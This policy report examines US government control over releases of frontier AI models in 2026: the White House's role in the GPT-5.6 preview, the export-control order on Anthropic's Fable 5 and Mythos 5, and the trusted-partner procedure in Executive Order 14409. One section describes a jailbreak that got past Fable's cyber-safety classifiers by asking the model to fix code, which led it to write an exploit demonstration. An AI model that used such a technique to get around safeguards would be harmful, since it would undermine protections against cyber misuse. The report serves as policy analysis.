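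For the preview, OpenAI invited organisations that already had an OpenAI account representative, according to *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. There was no application form or waiting list, and nobody could use the models in ChatGPT. Approval applied to particular accounts, so a company with access through OpenAI's API could not automatically use the models in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

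Membership of Trusted Access for Cyber did not qualify a security team for GPT-5.6, so a team that OpenAI had vetted for work with GPT-5.5 could still be unable to get access. This is odd for a restriction whose purpose was cybersecurity. The published rules favoured organisations with a close commercial relationship to OpenAI and did not mention how many people depended on their software. Officials may have considered this when they reviewed the names they received, but if so they did not publish the test they used.

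Companies that had tried the model before the preview were not guaranteed continued access. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote of a period when "we lost access to 5.6". Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes him without giving the cause. The government might have objected to his company, but OpenAI might equally have closed its earlier test to everyone or chosen to leave him off the list.

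Axios, Fortune and WIRED mention no refusals in their reports on the preview, but this is only weak evidence that there were none, because OpenAI would not describe the process in detail. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said that they sent the government a list and got feedback, and that they could not explain how the White House was approving customers. The number of companies at launch does not show whether any were refused either, because officials could have accepted all 20 names that OpenAI sent or struck 40 from a list of 60.

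### From the preview to general release

The limit lasted from 26 June to 9 July. OpenAI planned to add more customers in the second week, including some international partners. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that late on 7 July, OpenAI announced the general release date and said it was expanding preview access globally in the meantime.

CAISI, the government's testing centre, ran more tests between those dates. A source told Axios that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). On release day, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, who included Lutnick and Bessent, but he did not specify the changes (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

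Without those details, outsiders cannot judge what the 13 days achieved. The changes might have closed a serious gap in the safeguards, or they might have been small adjustments to reassure officials. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before the general launch anyway. The government's involvement may therefore have delayed the launch only slightly, though it kept most customers from using the model during the testing.

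### Why OpenAI objected

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request, and that their participation "has been shared with the government". It did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI had agreed to it because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. Meanwhile, it said, it would work with the administration on the procedure that the June executive order called for, so that later releases could follow a repeatable process.

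OpenAI makes money by selling access, so one would expect it to oppose a limit on customers. Its point about defenders is still good, because the security teams in its own vetted programme also had to wait.

Altman made the same point in his memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model" and would work with officials and the rest of the industry on a more sustainable approach, according to Axios. He was more favorable to government testing, which he called good on CNBC "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". He expected the next release to go more smoothly because OpenAI now understood the process. The process for approving customers in June does not seem to have been understandable, since OpenAI's own executives could not explain how the White House made its decisions.

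### Notification, consultation or veto

The accounts of the GPT-5.6 preview put the government's influence at different points on the scale.

| Account | What the government did | Degree of influence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, 26 June | Learned who was taking part | Notification |
| Briefing by OpenAI executives, in WIRED | Received a list and gave feedback | At least consultation |
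| Altman's memo to staff, in The Information | Approved access customer by customer | Veto |
| White House official, in Axios | Left the timing and scope of releases to companies | Consultation at most |

The first three accounts are compatible. OpenAI could have shared a list, received feedback on it, and treated a negative answer as final. "Shared with the government" would then be true but incomplete. Altman's memo is the most specific account of how much power the government had, and he was addressing employees who would have to carry out the launch. He also had some reason to stress the government's role, since staff and customers would be less annoyed with OpenAI about a delay that officials had imposed. But Roytburg and Nolan also report that customers needed government clearance, citing what OpenAI said on the day of the launch.

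After Axios reported that OpenAI had a "green light" for the general release of GPT-5.6, a White House official said, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary. The official cited the executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

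This description of the law is consistent with everything OpenAI said, because the company also called its cooperation voluntary. It does not settle what would have happened if OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 to a customer after officials objected. Altman's memo suggests that OpenAI did not think it could, and for those 13 days the arrangement is best described as a veto in practice, although officials may never have used it.

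The correspondence about the customer list would be the best evidence of whether officials had a veto. If it showed that OpenAI had admitted a customer over an official's objection, the case would be reclassified from a veto to consultation. An instruction to remove a name would confirm the veto. If OpenAI dropped a name after officials asked about it, the case would be harder to interpret, unless the messages also showed whether the company thought it had a choice.

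### The objections and the administration's replies

Some critics opposed restricting access at all. Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser by June, wrote on X that the United States would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In April he had reportedly shared the worry about Anthropic's computing capacity, and his doubts had helped to support the kind of intervention he was now warning against. Others feared that American companies would have to wait for officials while their Chinese rivals did not. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky thought investors would value AI companies less if the government could hold up their most important products.

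In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz roughly estimated that if American developers were about nine months ahead of Chinese ones, a two-month wait before each release would leave a seven-month lead, which he thought was enough. He noted that developers could keep training new models during the wait. By this reckoning, a 13-day preview does little harm to the country's position, but regular delays of several months would weaken it.

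Mowshowitz was far more worried about how the White House was choosing customers, which he called opaque and ad hoc. Many others made the same complaint. WCCB Charlotte reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, described the Mythos objection in April as part of an "informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In June he complained that there were no consistent rules or firm limits on the state's power. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, called the arrangement a "power grab" in Combs' *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*.

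The practical danger is favouritism. A company left off the list has no published criteria to cite and nowhere to appeal, while a rival on the list may be using a better model. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that it was "hard to build when there's a moving target". Written criteria would have problems too. The AI entrepreneur Siméon Campos warned that developers might game rules that relied on benchmarks.

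Few people defended the procedure, but some defended the government's involvement. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the AI subscription service Every, called it "super important" and wanted a better balance between safety and broad access. In April, Hashim criticised the Mythos objection as improvised, but also argued in Transformer that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy models that matter for national security.

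The administration replied in general terms. A White House spokesperson told The Information that the administration was working with AI companies on "shared approaches" to the technology's challenges. Combs reports that a State Department representative, asked by The National about the recent restrictions, said that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". The official who denied giving OpenAI a green light directly addressed the charge of licensing, but none of these replies explained how officials decided whether a customer could be trusted with GPT-5.6.

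## The export-control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, two weeks before the request to limit GPT-5.6, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Unlike the later request, the order had legal force. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that night. On 26 June Commerce let the company restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the order.

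### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. If a Fable 5 user asked for something that looked like hacking, classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) blocked the request, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

The government had helped test these safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had worked with US officials, UK AISI and private testers for thousands of hours in total. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had also approved the release.

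Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding in a phone call with the White House. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Officials may have accepted the launch at first and changed their minds after hearing from Amazon.

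At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, and the order also covered its own foreign employees. It therefore disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

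### The government's reasons

Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. He gave no evidence of this risk in the letter. Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, who had already left his White House post.

The official who spoke to Axios said that another company had alarmed the administration by claiming to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had gotten past the model's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes Sacks's harsher account, in which the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. The official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its national security systems, which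 might take a few weeks.

Concerns about China may also have contributed to the order. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), US officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

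None of these concerns matches the order well. A jailbreak of Fable works for an American criminal as well as a foreign one, and it is irrelevant to Mythos 5, whose users already had fewer safeguards to get past. If the government needed time to protect its own systems, it had reason to delay access for everyone. Concern about a partner with ties to China would justify removing that partner from Glasswing, but not barring a Canadian programmer from using Fable.

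Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He denied that it was based on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks of the model spreading. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The government has not disclosed what CAISI found before 12 June or whether it tested rival models in the same way.

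### Anthropic's answer and the experts' letter

In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic described the technique as asking Fable to read a body of code and fix any flaws. It said this had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

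Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution.

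Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and reached a similar view. She argued that defenders need a model that can fix bugs and write tests to confirm that a patch works, and that blocking this would only make Fable less useful for defence. Kahn, citing Axios, reports that an unnamed source said the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of reviewer might have helped bring on the order.

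On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, sent an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. More than 40 people had signed it by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Kahn counted about 100 signatories the next day, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later reported more than 120. The signatories included executives, academics and security specialists from companies such as Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Sophos.

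*An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* asked the government to lift the order and commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks. Its signatories accepted that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that these models were uniquely good at it. They argued that removing the models would therefore hurt defenders more than attackers, who had alternatives. Stamos told Axios that Fable could write a proof of concept, which demonstrates that a flaw can be exploited, but that only the restricted Mythos models could build a complete attack without human help.

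Many of the signatories work for companies that want to use these models, so they had an interest in the outcome. They also have relevant expertise, and anyone with access to the other models can check their main factual claim. The government has published no test results that contradict it.

But the comparison with other models covers only what Amazon's technique produced. Fable and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a much broader jailbreak of Fable could give the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted partners. Anthropic thought it likely that someone would eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. A government could reasonably have opposed Fable's release because of that risk, but it could have done so before the launch. Anthropic was open about the risk when it released the model, and Amazon's narrow finding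 did little to strengthen the objection.

### When access counts as an export

An export control is a legal requirement to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses. It issues the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

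Under US law, an export can take place without anything leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". The rule applies to "foreign persons", a term that excludes foreigners with permanent residence in the United States.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not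 have to approve an "is informed" letter.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

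The second provision explains why Lutnick wrote about military intelligence, but it is an awkward basis for a worldwide order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce could argue that a Chinese agency might open an account through someone in Singapore, so blocking only Chinese users would achieve little. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no earlier case in which Commerce used this ground to require licences for every foreign person.

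It is also doubtful that using a model online counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

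Commerce could reply that access may transfer some of the technology after all, because foreign developers can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build or use a controlled cyber tool.

Both arguments have gaps. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering, but giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes recover the source code from it. Rozenshtein's argument would cover only dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. Commerce had a stronger case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly,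 but they were a tiny share of the people who lost access.

Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the restrictions a week later.

### The approved list of 26 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on Monday 15 June, after virtual meetings over the weekend. Senior executives also joined the talks. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

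On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in "Annex A" of his letter. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

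Reports differ on the length of the list. Semafor put it at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a source gave Reuters the same figure and said many were Fortune 500 companies. The Wall Street Journal, which saw the letter, wrote of "dozens" of companies and partners, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Administration Lifts Some Limits on Anthropic's AI Models*. None of these accounts names the organisations.

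It is also unknown who chose the organisations on the list. Lutnick approved it, but Anthropic may have proposed every name, or officials may have added some and removed others. The list was shorter than Glasswing's earlier membership of about 200, but that does not prove that Commerce rejected any American applicant, because some Glasswing members were foreign and Anthropic described all the approved organisations as American.

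Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach someone who should not have them, and that suitable safeguards were in place. Anthropic described the recipients as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". An excluded company could not use either statement to find out why it was left off. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked Lutnick on 18 June what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), requested a reply by 26 June. Fatimah reported the next day that the administration had not revealed how or on what grounds it would vet organisations.

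The government had a veto, and its power was clearer than in the GPT-5.6 preview that began the same day. Anthropic would have risked prosecution if it had given Mythos 5 to a foreign partner without a licence. It was less clear whether American organisations outside the list needed an exemption. Anthropic understood the order as a ban on access by foreign nationals, so a small utility with only American staff might not have needed one. But Anthropic said it was restoring access for the "approved set of providers", and in practice the list of exemptions also determined which American organisations got the model.

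### The return of Fable 5

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. He cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

The main technical change Anthropic has described is a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, as Moussouris had warned. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the original order is harder to justify. CAISI's own report would show whether it is, particularly if it covered tests from before 12 June.

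Anthropic also committed to giving government officials expanded pre-release access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, telling them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic does not call its commitments conditions for lifting the controls, and it presents some as a continuation of earlier work.

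Nothing in the published commitments lets officials choose Anthropic's partners. Yet when the legal controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the approved US organisations. It no longer needed a licence to add other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad, but it was still coordinating with the government on their access.

### Whether a limit based on nationality can work

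With more notice, Anthropic might have managed a partial shutdown, for example by blocking foreign internet addresses and asking its remaining customers for proof of citizenship or permanent residence. The order took effect that evening, which left no time to check documents, and an internet address cannot show whether someone in Texas is a foreign national. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that closing the models to everyone may also have served a political purpose.

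The problem is harder when a business builds the model into its own products. Suppose an American software company uses Fable to answer customers' questions. Anthropic can see that the requests come from the company's account, but not who typed them. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that such a company might have to control use by its foreign staff and contractors, and check whether any automated system sends requests to a restricted model. Every business between Anthropic and the user would need to know the user's nationality, and Anthropic would have to trust their checks.

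Checking nationality is easier for Mythos 5, which has a small number of vetted partners. But large technology companies employ many foreign engineers, and removing them from security work would slow the repairs that the partners received the model to make. Rozenshtein makes a similar point about Anthropic, where the order could have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

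Nationality is also a poor guide to risk. A foreign intelligence service could use a stolen American login or pay an American to open an account, while the ban would keep out a British hospital's security team. Checks on a customer's identity, security and pattern of use are more likely to detect the intelligence service and can still allow the hospital access.

Commerce stopped sorting individuals by nationality when it partly lifted the order. The exemption of 26 June let foreign employees of approved organisations use Mythos 5. The approved organisations were still American, but an organisation's nationality is much easier to check than the citizenship of every user.

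## The executive order's procedure for choosing trusted partners

The administration was already preparing a gentler procedure when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June, invites developers to show the government their most capable cyber models early and to work with it in choosing the first outside users.

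Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) takes up less than one of the order's three pages because Trump left the details to several agencies, which had 60 days, until 1 August, to work them out. The White House has not published what they produced, so the order is still the best public guide to how the procedure is supposed to work.

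### Who designs the procedure

Three departments share responsibility for designing the procedure. The Treasury takes part directly, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acts through the NSA, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. They must consult three other officials.

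| Official | Role in designing the benchmark and framework | Role in the "covered frontier model" determination |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary | Designs | None stated |
| NSA Director, for the Secretary of War | Designs | Decides |
| CISA Director, for the Secretary of Homeland Security | Designs | Advises |
| National Cyber Director, for the White House chief of staff | Advises | Advises |
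| President's science and technology assistant | Advises | Advises |
| NIST Director, for the Commerce Secretary | Advises | None stated |

The order does not mention CAISI, although it was already testing models for the government. Its parent, NIST, advises on the design but has no stated role in deciding which models are covered. The Treasury's leading role is also unusual. The order also puts the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and a technology industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) could not see what expertise it had in that area. Mondaq's legal analysis, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, takes the clearinghouse's leadership as a sign that financial companies will have an important role.

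### How a model becomes "covered"

The agencies must first develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of how good a model is at cyber operations, and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Because only cyber capabilities count, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the procedure.

The NSA Director makes the determination, but the order is ambiguous about what he determines. The sentence giving him this power follows one about setting the threshold, so on a literal reading he decides how capable a model must be to qualify. A later clause lets developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a particular model qualifies, but it doesn't name an official.

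Most readers assume that the Director decides both. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) report in the Politico story *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* that a summary shared with industry in May gave the NSA the final say on which systems were covered. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects to this combination because nobody outside the agency could catch its mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the evaluation standards. Government agencies would still make the final decision. She accepts that the extra step would take time and resources.

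A developer can ask whether a model is covered while still developing it, so it may learn the answer well before launch. The order sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't specify who runs the tests. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the benchmark as one "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that developers might run at least some of the tests themselves. If officials run them, they will need to use the model before anyone knows whether it is covered. The preview window applies only to covered models, so the government could have access to a model for more than 30 days in total.

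Section 3 does not prevent the NSA Director from deciding that a model is covered when its developer has not asked for a decision. But the decision would have little effect under that section, because the developer can decline to provide the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the procedure could miss important models if major developers don't take part.

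### The government preview window

Once a model is covered, the developer may give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would still comply. The word "other" implies that the government counts as a trusted partner.

Many accounts describe the window as the last 30 days before public release. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, writes that the government would vet models for up to a month before the public gets them. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) and the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* say the same. Breaking Defense (2026) instead reports that both the government and selected private partners get the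 model for the 30 days before publication.

All of these descriptions leave out the partner stage. Under the order, the government gets access first, then the trusted partners, and general release follows. The Council on Foreign Relations, the Congressional Research Service, and IAPS, the institute that published *Asymmetry by Design*, all describe the window correctly. The common description is accurate only if a developer skips the partner stage and releases a covered model to everyone at once.

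The order also gives no reason for the government's access to the model. O'Brien describes the purpose as vetting national security risks, but he also quotes a White House post that gives the aims as securing critical infrastructure and strengthening "the government’s own cyber defenses", which suggests the government would use the model as well as test it. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to look for offensive and defensive applications. Access is subject to confidentiality, security, intellectual-property and use requirements, and a developer could try to negotiate a ban on offensive work. Section 3 does not require an agency that finds a software flaw during the window to tell the software's maker.

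### A worked timeline

Suppose a developer has a new model in early 2027, wants selected partners to have it by the end of March, and gives the government the full 30 days.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Where the timing comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The developer asks whether the model is covered | The developer's choice |
| 15 February | The government answers that it is | Invented, since the order sets no deadline |
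| 1 March | The government preview window opens | 30 days before the planned partner release |
| 31 March | Trusted partners get the model | The developer's plan |
| 12 May | The public gets the model | Invented, since the order sets no length for the partner period |

In this example, the government gets the model 30 days before the partners, and the partners get it 42 days before the public. General release comes 72 days after the window opens. Someone who thought the window ended with public release would expect the model on 31 March, six weeks too early.

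The developer and the government would presumably agree on the partners in February or March, but the order sets no date for that either. If they were still arguing on 31 March, the developer would have to choose between delaying the partner release and going ahead with the partners already agreed on.

The partner period could be much shorter or longer than 42 days. If it lasted 13 days, as the GPT-5.6 preview did, the public would get the model on 13 April. If the developer never planned a general release, as with Claude Mythos Preview, the partner period would have no end date. The order limits only how long the government has the model before the partners get it, although the partner period determines how long everyone else waits.

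### The clause against mandatory licensing

Before the May draft, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, points out that both the draft and the signed order rule this out. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models.

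This clause is relevant to partner selection as well as public release, because giving a model to a hospital or a bank is a form of distribution. A binding rule that officials must approve each recipient would closely resemble preclearance, so section 3 is a weak legal basis for a veto over partners.

However, the protection covers only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Commerce based its June order to Anthropic on export-control law, so the clause in section 3 did not forbid it. The clause also cannot stop officials from informally pressuring a developer.

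### What changed after the May draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on Thursday 21 May, with technology executives beside him. He called off the signing hours beforehand, telling reporters that he "didn’t like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

According to Cai and colleagues, David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had reviewed the draft that week and White House officials believed he would support it, but he began raising concerns on Wednesday night. A senior official said Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning without telling anyone and "derailed it". He reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that government reviews would slow them down, and that a voluntary system might later become mandatory.

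Sacks was probably not the only cause. Cai and colleagues also report that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony at short notice. Axios reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports that Musk denied helping to stop the order and wrote that he still did not know what was in it.

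Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* contains the full text of the leaked draft. Section 3 of the order differs from the draft in two notable ways, which BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) also identifies. The order shortened the preview window from up to 90 days to up to 30, and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

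Three unnamed people told Politico that some in industry had wanted a window of only 14 days. The difference is clear if the hypothetical developer again hands over its model on 1 March, uses the whole window, and keeps the partner period at 42 days.

| Length of window | Partners get the model | The public gets the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (industry proposal) | 15 March | 26 April |
| 30 days (signed order) | 31 March | 12 May |
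| 90 days (May draft) | 30 May | 11 July |

A longer window would not necessarily delay a release by its full length. A developer could hand over the model while still running its own safety tests, or offer less than the maximum time. But using the full 90 days would have taken up much of the defenders' head start. The Congressional Research Service, however, warns that reviewers may not have enough time to find the risks.

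The change for Commerce was smaller. The draft named the NIST Director, while the signed order names the Commerce Secretary acting "through" the NIST Director. NIST was already part of Commerce, and its role is still to advise. The new wording made it clear that Secretary Howard Lutnick's department would be part of the discussions, but it gave him no power to approve releases or partners.

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross with reviving the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration it could not put the matter off forever. Sacks joined a White House meeting by phone on Monday 1 June. Trump approved the order that night, apparently satisfied that enough of the industry would accept 30 days. Aides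 finished the wording the next morning.

How much Sacks won is disputed. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits him with the shorter window and the voluntary framework, and says that he and another official, Ryan Baasch, pushed for the clause against licensing. The claim about the shorter window is consistent with the documents. The voluntary framework and the clause cannot have been concessions made after 21 May, because the May draft was already voluntary and contained an identical clause. Sacks may have won them earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports that an early draft would have been mandatory. He may also have defended them in the last days against officials who wanted to go further.

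Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, thought that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war". Comparing the two versions supports him on partner selection. Both contain the same clause under which developers and the government choose partners together, so the dispute did not change the government's role in deciding who gets early access.

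### What the selection clause leaves open

That one-sentence clause would let developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access, in order to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. "Collaborate" must mean more than notifying officials, since a developer that only sent them a finished list would not be selecting partners with them. Beyond that, the text leaves at least five questions unanswered.

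- Who proposes names? Either side could. The order separately tells Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate, so CISA has a reason to suggest organisations like these. But section 3 does not require the developer to consider them. Mondaq advises interested companies to approach the agencies early, which would favour those with lawyers and lobbyists in Washington.

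- What happens if the two sides disagree? The order has no tiebreaker and does not even name an official to speak for the government on partners. The ban on preclearance suggests that the developer can go ahead, which would make the government's role consultation. If the unpublished framework says that both sides must agree on every name, officials have a veto within the procedure, though a developer could still leave it.

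- What criteria apply? The two purposes exclude almost nobody, since nearly any technology company could claim to promote secure innovation. The order has no test of a partner's own security, ownership, or ability to repair the flaws it finds. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and CISA.

- Can a partner lose its place? The clause covers only selection. A partner might suffer a serious breach, or a foreign company might buy it, and the order does not say whether officials could then demand its removal. The developer could probably end access under its own contract, but that would be the developer's decision.

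- Can an excluded organisation appeal? The order provides no appeal, and nobody has to tell an organisation that it was considered and turned down. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. A company would therefore need to base a lawsuit on some other law.

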